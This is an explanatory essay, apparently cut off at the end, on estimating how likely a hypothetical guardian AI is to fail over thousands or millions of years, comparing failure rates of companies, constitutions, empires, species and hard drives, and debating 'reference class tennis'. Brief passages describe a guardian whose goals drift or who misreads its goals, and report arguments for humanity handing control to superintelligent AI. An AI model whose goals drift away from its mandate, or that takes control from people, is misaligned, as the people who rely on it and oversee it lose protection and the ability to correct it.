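# Combining competing reference classes when estimating the long-run failure risk of a guardian AI

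## What is being estimated and why the comparison matters

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than people, that has lasting responsibility for protecting humanity from catastrophe. Those who take the idea seriously mostly worry about engineered plagues, nuclear war and future technologies that might let a small group destroy a civilisation. The guardian can't let even one such disaster happen for as long as there are people to protect, which could be thousands or millions of years. Nobody has ever built a guardian, so the chance that one would last that long can't be estimated by counting past failures. People who want a number use the failure record of something else, such as companies, countries, species or machines, and the number depends heavily on which they choose.

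### Who has proposed a guardian

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched a guardian AI perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and a built-in goal of preventing technologies that would threaten its work. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then, people would have time to work out how to handle the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence that Goertzel thinks is probably near. In a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also allowed for a nanny that would hold the Singularity off "eternally".

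The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the political position a guardian AI might occupy in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. That agency could be something other than an AI. A guardian AI also wouldn't have to be a singleton, although one that had to stop every catastrophe everywhere would come close.

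The same thought is also used to argue for AI in general. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records five speakers arguing that humanity already faces threats to its existence, that advanced AI could neutralise them, and that AI is therefore more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. A related argument caused a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. On this reasoning, once an AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational. Mills attributed a version of this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,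 who rejected the description the same day. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

Proponents quoted by Mills compare the handover to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once accident figures show that the cars are safer. But those figures come from many cars making many trips, whereas a guardian would be one system with a single period of operation.

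### Three kinds of failure

Guardian failure means that the guardian permanently stops protecting people because it breaks down, its goals change, or it is defeated. Temporary lapses and planned handovers, like the one in Goertzel's design, do not count. Guardian failure is also distinct from human extinction, since people might outlive their guardian and even build another. The chance that the builders' guardian never works at all is a separate question from how long a working guardian lasts.

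*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that institutions run by AI could last for millions of years. The argument has three main parts, on preserving information, preventing drift and preventing disruption, which correspond roughly to the three kinds of failure.

Breakdown is the simplest kind of failure. The guardian's hardware may wear out, its stored instructions may decay, or a disaster may destroy the sites where it runs. If copies exist in many places, a local accident does little harm, so the main concern is a breakdown that affects every copy.

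A guardian whose goals have changed keeps running perfectly well but no longer protects. This can happen even if its instructions are copied accurately. A guardian has to keep learning about a changing world, and in humans, the only available example of general intelligence, values seem to be spread over many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AI's values are like that, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say, it is hard to be confident that new experience would never shift them. Goertzel is less worried about a slide into tyranny, because he sees "power corrupts" as a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems. But he concedes that an AI might come to read loosely worded goals in a way its makers never intended, and that this problem has no perfect solution. Such a misreading counts as a change in goals because the guardian stops protecting even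 though the wording stays the same.

Defeat means that something overpowers the guardian. It might be a group that evades its defences and builds an AI of comparable strength, or an alien civilisation that is already stronger when the two meet.

Each kind of failure has its own annual rate, and the total rate is their sum. If a guardian has a 1 in a billion chance each year of breaking down and a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing its goals, its total rate is about 1 in 10,000, and superb engineering against breakdown has barely reduced it. A reference class may also be relevant to one kind of failure and hardly at all to the others. For example, machines break down but are seldom conquered, so their record is useful for estimating the risk of breakdown, while the record of states is more useful for estimating the risk of conquest.

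### Failure rate and survival probability

The failure rate, r, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance of failing in the next year, given survival so far. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance of surviving to the end of year t.

To last t years a guardian has to get through every one of them. If the failure rate never changes, its chance of getting through a single year is 1 − r, and its chance of getting through t years is 1 − r multiplied by itself t times. For small r this is almost exactly

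S(t) = exp(−rt),

where exp is the exponential function, and exp(−1) is about 0.37. Only the product of rate and time matters. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the product over 1,000 years is 1, and the survival probability is about 37%. Over a million years the product is 1,000, and the survival probability is a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros before any other digit appears. Practically nil, in other words.

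Rearranging the formula gives the annual failure rate required for a chosen probability of survival: r = −ln S(t) / t, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, r must be about 0.105 divided by a million, or roughly 1 in 10 million a year. Even a 50% chance of lasting that long requires a rate of about 1 in 1.4 million. A nanny that has to last only 200 years has a 90% chance of doing so at a rate of about 1 in 1,900. For the same 90% chance, the million-year guardian's annual failure rate must therefore be one five-thousandth of the temporary nanny's.

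| Annual failure rate | Survival over 200 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 0.005% | practically nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.998% | 99.99% | 90% |

Confusing the bottom two rows makes little difference when planning for the next thousand years, but over a million years it means mistaking probable survival for almost certain failure, or the reverse.

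A constant rate is a simplification. A guardian might be most likely to fail early, while it still has undiscovered flaws, or it might become more fragile as the world moves away from the one its designers knew. If the rate varies, the sum of the yearly rates over the whole period replaces rt. This does not relax the requirement much. A 90% chance of surviving a million years still requires a total of about 0.1, so the yearly rate has to average about 1 in 10 million. A single century at 1 in 1,000 per year would bring the total to about 0.1 by itself.

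### One case, many classes

With no guardians to observe, the usual way to estimate r is to use a reference class, a set of past cases whose record is the basis for estimating the probability in a new case. The Victorian logician John Venn described a problem with this method. He imagined a John Smith, thirty years old, living in India and suffering from cancer, and asked whether he would live another year. Suppose that 98 in 100 men of thirty do so, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with that cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups. The figures can all be true because each describes a different set of people, and they conflict only when someone tries to derive a single expectation about Smith from them.

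Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, made the general point that one case falls into many reference classes, and different classes give it different probabilities. This is called the reference class problem. It applies even if probability is defined as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because a reasonable degree of belief about a new case also has to rest on some comparison.

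Venn thought the problem mild when the classes are nested, as men are within mammals and mammals within animals. The figures then become less apt as the class widens, but they seldom clash badly. The problem is much worse when the classes only partly overlap. Suppose nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both figures apply to an English consumptive, but they support opposite advice, and a doctor can't tell from the figures alone which advice to give.

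Car insurers routinely deal with drivers who belong to several reference classes with different claim rates. For example, a driver might be twenty-two, live in a quiet village and own a small family car. Using invented figures, 12 in 100 drivers under twenty-five might make a claim in a given year, compared with 4 in 100 drivers in villages like hers and 6 in 100 owners of that model. An insurer would estimate her chance of making a claim at 12%, 4% or 6%, depending on which class it used.

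The insurer has two ways out. It can pull the files on young village drivers with small cars and count their claims separately. And if there are too few of those files, it can fall back on selling a great many policies: as Venn observed, a premium based on any one of the true averages comes right in the long run, provided the customers keep arriving in the usual proportions. (They may not. Once people learn which heading is cheapest, they will apply under it.)

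A guardian can also be classified in several ways. It is an institution, because people set it up with a mandate, and institutions can drift from their mandates. It is something like a state, because it holds power over a territory and has to keep rivals down. It resembles an organism or a whole species, because it maintains and copies itself while its surroundings change. It is also a machine, with parts that wear out and spares to replace them. Each description is accurate as far as it goes, and the classes overlap without one containing another, as Englishness and consumption do. The records for these classes suggest annual failure rates that differ by many orders of magnitude, so the implied chance of surviving a million years ranges from near certainty to effectively zero.

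Neither of the insurer's options is available here. There are no records for things that are at once institution, state, organism and machine and also far more capable than people. And with a single guardian, errors can't cancel out across many cases.

### The outside view and the inside view

Before choosing among reference classes, a forecaster has to decide whether to reason from a record of similar cases or from the details of the case in hand. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report on expert forecasting for the US defence research agency. They called evidence about the particular case singular information, and knowledge of how similar cases turned out distributional information. For a new novel, the plot and the author's style are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. They found that people rely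 on singular information even when it is sparse and unreliable.

Kahneman and Tversky's main illustration was planning. Scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite years of missing their own deadlines, because they take what Kahneman and Tversky called an internal approach and think through the parts of the plan. A building is finished on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people are bad at estimating that chance intuitively. The same arithmetic applies to a guardian. If a designer identifies a thousand separate ways it could fail, each with a rate of 1 in 10 million a year, the total rate is about 1 in 10,000 a year. A planner using the external approach starts from how long similar projects usually take instead of listing possible mishaps.

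The names now in use, inside view and outside view, came later. Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traces them to a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft textbook would take to finish. The answers clustered around two years. He asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other such teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. He had not previously connected what he knew of those teams with his own forecast, which had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke, and he defends the method on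 the general ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attributed overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

Taking the outside view means estimating from the record of a reference class, while taking the inside view means estimating from the workings of the particular case. Forecasters now also use "outside view" to mean trend extrapolation, deference to experts, or suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction, none of which requires a reference class. Someone taking the inside view of a guardian would ask how many copies of it exist, how it stores its goals and which rivals could reach it. Someone taking the outside view would ask how long similar things usually last, and would face Venn's difficulty again in deciding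 which things count as similar.

Kahneman and Tversky recognised that difficulty. They noted that a publisher forecasting a book's sales could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. They also described some forecasting problems as essentially unique, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, where the expert has little or no information beyond the particular case. For projects that seem too different to compare, they suggested changing the quantity, for example from the cost of developing each technology to the percentage by which each project overruns its budget. An annual failure rate similarly allows comparison between a bank, a dynasty and a species of beetle, which have little in common except that each has some chance of ending in a given year.

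## The failure rates that institutions, states, organisms and machines suggest

The annual failure rate in a record is the number of failures divided by the total years all the cases survived. If a group of companies traded for a combined 1,000 years and 20 failed, the rate is 2% a year. When the rate is the same at every age, it also equals 1 divided by the average lifespan, so things that last 50 years on average fail at a rate of 1 in 50 a year. Many studies report a half-life, the time by which half the cases have failed. Dividing 0.69 by the half-life gives the rate.

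### Companies and constitutions

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a commercial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's age made little difference to its risk of dying, so one that had traded for thirty years was about as likely to die in the next year as one that had traded for ten.

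The rate depends on how one treats the companies that were still trading in 2009, whose full lifespans were not yet known. Leaving them out removes many of the longest-lived companies, and half of the remainder die within about seven years. When Daepp and colleagues included them, counting the years each had survived so far, the half-life rose to about twelve years and the rate fell to 5.8% a year, or 1 in 17. Fitting a curve to the share of companies surviving at each age gave a slightly higher rate, 7.4%.

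A national constitution is arguably a closer match for a guardian, since its drafters usually want it to bind a powerful body indefinitely. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) follows 792 constitutional systems from 1789 to 2006 and estimates that half end by age 18 and 19% reach 50. A constant failure rate of 3.3% a year, or 1 in 30, would also leave 19% in force at 50. In the paper's theory, the main danger is a leader who wants more power than the document allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it.

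The three political scientists later gave somewhat lower rates. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, as putting the peak risk at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year, at age fifteen, falling to 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. These rates are hard to reconcile with the book's summary, according to which only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. About 60% would last that long even if the peak rate applied at every age. The discrepancy is less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the differences between reference classes.

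### States and empires

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman analysed 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted 220 years on average, as Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reported. Their lifespans fitted a constant failure rate, which would be 1 in 220 a year. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found an average of 298 years, or a failure rate of about 1 in 300 a year.

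If the failure rate is constant, the standard deviation of the lifespans, a measure of how widely they vary, should equal their average, and half the cases should have ended by 69% of that average. Ciliberti's empires come close on both counts, with a standard deviation of 310 years and half having ended by 210 years.

An empire gains no safety from having survived for centuries. Ciliberti explains that it competes with other powers for the same resources, and they keep adapting too. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, in which a species has to keep evolving merely to hold its position against others that are also evolving. The explanation would apply only to a guardian that had rivals.

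*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found instead that a state's risk of ending climbs steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. The study used 324 pre-modern states from the team's own MOROS (Mortality of States) dataset and 291 political units from Seshat, a historical databank. Team member Luke Kemp's BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), adds that the pattern remains when dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived than other states, are excluded.

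### People and species

Ageing is much more severe in people. A person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). For a young adult in a rich country, that risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. After ten doublings, which take only 60 to 70 years, it is about 1,000 times higher, and death within the year is almost certain. Someone who assumed that the young adult's risk would never change would predict another thousand years of life, on average. If a guardian ages, relying on its early record could lead to the same kind of error.

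A life expectancy of 80 years means an average death rate of 1 in 80 a year over a lifetime. Species last far longer than their members because the members reproduce. Palaeontologists commonly put the average duration of a mammal species at around a million years, which gives an extinction rate of about 1 in a million a year, though estimates differ by a factor of two or more. Fossils show the dates of the oldest and youngest known specimens rather than when a species began and ended, and a rare or short-lived species may have left no fossils at all.

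### Hard drives and their backups

The cloud storage company Backblaze has kept failure records on its hard drives for 13 years. Over that period the drives failed at a rate of 1.30% a year, or 1 in 77. Its 2025 analysis covered 344,196 drives, which failed at a rate of 1.36% a year. StorageReview's *Backblaze Q3 2025 Drive Stats* reports that the long-term figures cover 402,675 drives and more than 527 million days of operation, or about 1.4 million years. That is longer than the million years a guardian might have to last, but it is the sum of many short records, which average three and a half years per drive. The data therefore contain almost no evidence about how often drives fail at the age of thirty, let alone a thousand.

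A designer can get a far lower failure rate from the same drives by keeping copies. Suppose that three drives hold the same data, and a technician replaces any failed drive at the end of each week. At 1.3% a year, each drive has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing in a given week. If the drives fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same week is

(1/4,000)³ = 1 in 64 billion.

There are 52 weeks in a year, so the system loses its data at a rate of about 1 in 1.2 billion a year.

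That rate comes from multiplying three ordinary failure rates together, which is valid only if the drives fail independently. Nobody has observed a rate like it. In late 2025 one of Backblaze's older drive models was failing at an annual rate of 10.29%. All of its drives sat in the same part of a data centre, and the staff's working theory was that they were sensitive to vibration. Three copies on one vibrating rack, or exposed to the same rare disaster, would fail together much more often than calculated.

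### The rates side by side

The table projects each rate forward on the assumption that it never changes, using S(t) = exp(−rt). A dagger (†) marks a projection to an age that no case in the record has reached.

| Reference class | Basis of the rate | Annual failure rate | Longest period observed | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Daepp and colleagues | 1 in 17 | 60 years | practically nil† | practically nil† |
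| National constitutions | Elkins and colleagues | 1 in 30 | 217 years | practically nil† | practically nil† |
| Hard drives | Backblaze | 1 in 77 | 13 years | 0.0002%† | practically nil† |
| People | Life expectancy of 80 years | 1 in 80 | about 120 years | 0.0004%† | practically nil† |
| Empires | Ciliberti | 1 in 298 | about 2,000 years | 3.5% | practically nil† |
| Mammal species | Round figure from fossils | 1 in 1 million | several million years | 99.9% | 37% |
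| Three copies on hard drives | Calculation | 1 in 1.2 billion | none | 99.9999%† | 99.9%† |

The 1,000-year figure for empires fits the data. A constant failure rate predicts that about six of Ciliberti's 168 empires would last that long, and at least five did.

For companies, the projection fails much sooner. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if the world has 100 million companies and about 10% fail each year, about 4,500 should reach the age of 100 and none should reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi reputedly dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. The 10% rate came from listed American companies, and old family firms are not a random sample of those. Projecting far beyond a record is difficult because the cases that last longest may be unlike the ones that supplied the rate.

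The row for people is wrong in the other direction. At a constant rate, a person would have a 1 in 270,000 chance of living for a thousand years, and tens of thousands of the people now alive would do so. None will, because the risk of death keeps doubling with age.

### What counts as death

Bankruptcies and liquidations made up 8% of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45%, and an acquired company often carries on inside its new owner. Counting only bankruptcies and liquidations lowers the annual failure rate from 1 in 17 to about 1 in 215 and raises the projected chance of lasting 1,000 years from almost zero to about 1%. The narrower count may suit a guardian better, because a guardian that merged with another system would not have failed as long as the protection continued.

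Historians disagree even more about when a state has ended. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an ending may be a full collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or just a new dynasty after a coup. The Byzantine Empire could have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Turks, in 1204, when crusaders sacked it, or in the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its territory. The earliest and latest dates are about 800 years apart, more than twice the average lifespan of an empire. Kemp also left out 30 political units whose statehood or dates were too uncertain. Two of them, Elam (in what is now Iran) and Venice, are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data.

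All these records count when something stops existing, whereas a guardian fails when it stops protecting people. For example, the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned Chile's 1980 constitution, which put the practices of military rule into law. It was heavily amended and survived the return to democracy, so the data count it as a survivor even though its original purpose is gone. Elkins and colleagues found that flexible amendment procedures help constitutions last, so some of the longest-lived may have lasted because they could change. The record of constitutions therefore understates failure through changed goals, and the record of species omits it because species have no mandate to abandon.

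Counting each replaced constitution as a death can also overstate how often systems of government fail. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, but its system of government hardly changed during what Elkins and colleagues describe as consistently authoritarian rule.

### Age and missing cases

Young states may seem safer than old ones partly because many short-lived states are missing from the record. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also have classed it as an uprising. Most of the Seshat data were recorded for dates a century apart, so a state that rose and fell between two of those dates could easily be missing.

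Wand tested whether missing states could explain the pattern. If every state has the same constant failure rate, a, the number that end at age t falls off as exp(−at). Wand assumed that a state of that age has a chance of 1 − exp(−bt) of entering the records, where b sets how quickly a state becomes noticeable. This chance is close to zero for a very young state and close to 1 for an old one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the lifespans that historians would see:

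exp(−at) × [1 − exp(−bt)].

The model's distribution of lifespans rises to a peak and then declines, much like the recorded one, even though the risk of collapse never changes. Compared with the model in which states become more fragile with age, it fits the MOROS data practically as well and the Seshat data slightly less well.

The disagreement matters much more for a guardian that has to last 200 years than for one that has to last a million. In both models the risk is constant for old states, and a long projection depends almost entirely on that later rate. But if Scheffer and colleagues are right, the later rate is higher than a rate calculated from the average lifespan, because the average includes two relatively safe centuries at the start.

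Leaving out survivors biases a failure rate upwards. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) explains that Scheffer's team stopped at 1800 partly because many later states still exist. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100. This makes constitutions look more fragile than they are, since many of the 900 dated from after 1914 and could not yet have reached that age.

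The published failure rate of hard drives depends partly on how their owner manages them. When Backblaze's staff saw the high failure rate in the older model, which was about seven and a half years old, they scheduled the drives for replacement. Replacing the drives most likely to break is sensible, but it also keeps the fleet's failure rate low. The published rate therefore describes a fleet that people look after, and it would be a poor guide to a machine that had to look after itself for thousands of years.

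Rates also change over time. *In Search of Limits* shows that the death rate of American women fell at all ages between 1900 and 1992. Constitutions seem to have become shorter-lived, lasting an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since, although Elkins and colleagues warn against inferring a trend before allowing for other causes. *On the Mortality of Companies* finds that businesses in data from 1947 to 1954 died faster than start-ups founded since 1994. If rates can change this much within a century or so, a rate from any one period is weak evidence about the next million years.

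### Individuals and lineages

Chinese history gives very different annual failure rates depending on whether the unit is an emperor, a dynasty or the office of emperor. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* describes a study of emperors' reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. The reigns ended at a constant rate with a half-life of 10 years, so an emperor had about a 1 in 14 chance of losing the throne in any year, by death or otherwise. Kemp mentions another study that covered 22 dynasties over almost the same period, which gives a rate of about 1 in 100. The office of emperor ended once in more than 2,100 years, which gives a rate of about 1 in 2,100, but this rests on a single event.

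Some datasets do not use the same unit throughout. Ciliberti's data treat the Roman and Byzantine empires as one empire but count each Chinese dynasty separately. Treating imperial China as one empire would replace many short lifespans with one very long one.

The gap is even wider in biology. A human red blood cell lasts about four months, a person perhaps eighty years, and a mammal species around a million years, which is roughly three million times as long as the cell. A person outlasts their red blood cells because the body makes new ones, and a species outlasts its members because they have offspring.

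A guardian that ran as many copies could resemble either a species or a single animal, depending on the kind of failure. Losing a copy to a fire in a data centre would be like the death of one member of a species, which hardly matters to the species as a whole. But members of a species differ, so a disease that kills most of them may spare a few, whereas identical copies would share any flaw in the guardian's goals or software. For the risk of such a flaw, the copies are more like the cells of a single animal.

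### How far apart the rates are

The highest observed rate in the table is 1 in 17 a year, for listed companies, and the lowest is 1 in a million a year, for mammal species. They differ by a factor of nearly 60,000. Including the calculated rate for three copied drives raises that factor to about 70 million.

Better data would not close the gap between the reference classes' failure rates. Counting only bankruptcies and liquidations as company failures lowers the company rate by a factor of about 12, and the competing estimates for empires differ by less than a factor of two. Only changing the unit, such as from a cell to a species, moves a rate by an amount comparable to the gap, and that means choosing a different reference class.

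Rounded annual failure rates are accurate enough for comparing ways of combining the classes. We can use 1 in 100 for organisations, which is between the rate for all company deaths and the rate for bankruptcies and liquidations alone. The rate is about 1 in 200 for states, 1 in a million for species, and 1 in a billion for a redundant machine, as its designer might claim. At these rates, an organisation lasts a century on average and the machine a billion years. The chance of surviving a million years is practically nil for the organisation and the state, 37% for the species and 99.9% for the machine.

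## Reference class tennis: disputes over where a guardian belongs

The reference classes have such different failure rates that people have a motive to choose the one that supports their existing view of a guardian, calling it a machine if they want to trust it or an organisation if they distrust the idea. Forecasters use the term "reference class tennis" for the resulting argument, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that suits its own conclusion.

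### Origins of the phrase

Such disputes predate the term "reference class tennis." In October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used a mailing list to debate when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky saw no past situation similar enough to support an outside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) defended collecting all the events that someone predicted while saying that nothing similar had ever happened, and counting how many came true. A long-lived guardian would belong in that class. Yudkowsky objected that anyone inventing the class would already have a good idea of what the count would show. He wanted to reserve the term "outside view" for cases where a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. Hanson replied that people judge individual cases so badly that even a crude outside view is usually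 a big improvement.

In a November 2009 comment on taw (2009), *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a blog post by a pseudonymous writer, Yudkowsky observed that many disputes between would-be rationalists end in "a game of reference class tennis". He suspected that people reach beliefs partly by intuition, then cite similar-looking cases when they have to explain themselves. His own rule was to stop comparing cases and look at how the thing works. Another commenter gave the example of meeting a bear, which would seem harmless if classed with land mammals but dangerous if classed with carnivorous predators. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are insects and other tiny animals, which makes them the safer class. Someone facing a bear can settle the matter by looking at its claws, but nobody can yet inspect a guardian AI.

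Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, described three rival classes for a self-improving AI. In one, taw put belief in such an AI among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by taw's count had come true 0% of the time. Hanson had compared it with four earlier jumps in the pace of growth (the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and predicted that after the next one, growth would double every week or two. Yudkowsky, if he had to choose a class, would use one with two members, the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. He would conclude from those that people who expect things to carry on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative". He complained that whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it resembled one class rather than the others. People could likewise compare a guardian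 to an empire if it fell to a rival after 300 years, or to a species if it lasted a million.

Hanson protested that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that each category's past reliability was what mattered. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, quotes Hanson as preferring categories that a substantial intellectual community has already found useful. That standard excludes classes made up for the occasion, but it doesn't help much with a guardian, because historians, palaeontologists, engineers and students of organisations have all long found their own categories useful.

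### Three marks of the game

In 2012 Yudkowsky set out what distinguishes reference class tennis from ordinary comparison. He was arguing with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI might take the form of a "tool AI". A tool AI would give advice and leave the action to people, much as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky named three marks:

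- There are many possible reference classes, and everyone has a different favourite.
- The new case differs from the members of the class more than the members differ from each other.
- People cite the class to end the discussion, on the ground that things always turn out that way.

Yudkowsky argued that Google Maps and the review site Yelp resemble each other far more than either resembles a powerful AI. Karnofsky might also have picked the class to fit his conclusion, since plenty of software gives no advice at all. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had used the comparison to close off debate, but only slightly, and less than Hanson had.

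Some commenters thought Yudkowsky was playing reference class tennis too. One said that refusing every class still puts the subject in one, the class of things that people understand best by studying the details and ignoring the record. Someone retorted that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour. The retort is fair, since declining to compare is not a comparison, but a person who declines still needs some other way to get a number. Yudkowsky's alternative, which he calls the weak inside view, is to reason about causes and draw only loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments are lopsided. By his own description, it can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year from one of 1 in 10 million, which a million-year forecast has to do. taw asked whether any evidence showed that the method beats chance. Hanson, who was also sceptical, proposed collecting past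 disputes and checking which style of argument had proved correct.

Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky's definition applies only to people who are reasoning badly, so accusing someone of tennis assumes that they are wrong and can end a discussion as effectively as crying "outside view". This is a good objection to the mark about ending discussion, which concerns people's manners more than the quality of their evidence. It is weaker against the other two marks, because an observer can check whether the parties favour different classes, and whether the new case is an outlier, without first deciding who is right.

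### Replacing the class with an explanation

Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn’t magic*, proposed settling disputes over reference classes by finding out why the cases in a class turn out as they do. His example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for higher test scores, the schools find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Once people understand this, they can ask whether anyone with a reason to distort a new policy's measure is able to do so, instead of arguing about whether the policy belongs with past failures. A shoe factory rewarded for each pair it makes can distort its output figures, but it has no reason to falsify its sales to influence interest rates, because its sales are a tiny part of the national figure that the central bank watches.

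The same approach makes some of the guardian dispute more tractable. If empires fall because rivals keep adapting, as Ciliberti suggests, what matters is whether a guardian would have rivals that could adapt, not whether it is "really" an empire. Answering that question still wouldn't give a failure rate, which would require estimates of how often a dangerous rival would arise and how often the guardian would miss it. Armstrong's remedy calls for a model with enough variables and enough data, but there are no guardians to provide data for either estimate.

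People can also disagree about whether an explanation is good enough. Armstrong doubted that a single cause connects human evolution, farming and industry, because each already has a decent explanation specific to its time and place. A commenter replied that changes in how innovations spread might connect several of them, and that Armstrong kept repeating his conclusion without strong reasons. The argument that a guardian must fail because everything fails has a similar problem. Companies often disappear in mergers, empires lose to competitors, and species die out when their surroundings change faster than they do. If those causes have little in common, these endings are weak evidence about how soon a guardian would fail.

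### Draws from the same bag

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the term "outside view". Someone had told him that because nobody had seen an AI take off (advance very rapidly to and beyond human ability), any forecast of a takeoff had to use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought the opposite, that the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to study. He guessed that only about 20% of the uses he heard involved a reference class, and thought the rest gained credibility from experiments that had tested something else. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to call it an analogy if they had only a few loosely similar cases.

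Yudkowsky replied that people would start calling their analogies reference classes. To separate the two, he restated his point about dissimilarity as a rule that an argument is an analogy if the new case is less like the examples than the examples are like each other. He said the experiments that favour the outside view all involve drawing again from "the same bag". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives the example of a student who planned to finish the last three assignments nine or ten days early but finished them one or two days early. If the student now plans to finish the next one eight days early, one day early is a better forecast, because the same person is doing the same kind of work.

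A commenter answered that the difference is one of degree. Even someone predicting how late they will buy this year's Christmas presents has to assume that this year resembles earlier ones and decide whether to count the last ten years, all of adult life or every year since birth. That seems right, but the difference is large, because someone estimating a guardian's failure rate has to choose between classes as unlike as banks and beetles, rather than between overlapping sets of their own Decembers.

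Another commenter defended reference classes as a discipline on judgement. In the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants could have put any political event into many different classes, yet the good forecasters managed to choose sensibly. The commenter conceded that the freedom to choose might be a much bigger problem elsewhere, and gave an example where a class had helped. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had already described machines as insect-like in 1990, and Bostrom in 1998 had said the same of machines from the 1970s. If experts form that impression decades apart about very different machines, the latest such impression isn't worth much. (Bostrom's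 remark, someone else suggested, may have been a joke.)

That class consists of human judgements about AI, not AIs. *The Outside View isn't magic* makes a similar exception for human bias, on the grounds that people keep the same biases when the subject changes. This matters for the designer's claim that a guardian would fail once in a billion years. Nobody has a record of guardians, but engineers have often estimated the reliability of their own systems, and people estimating a guardian's reliability might make the same mistakes as those engineers.

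### A match over the guardian

Suppose that a defender, who expects a guardian to last, argues with a doubter, who does not.

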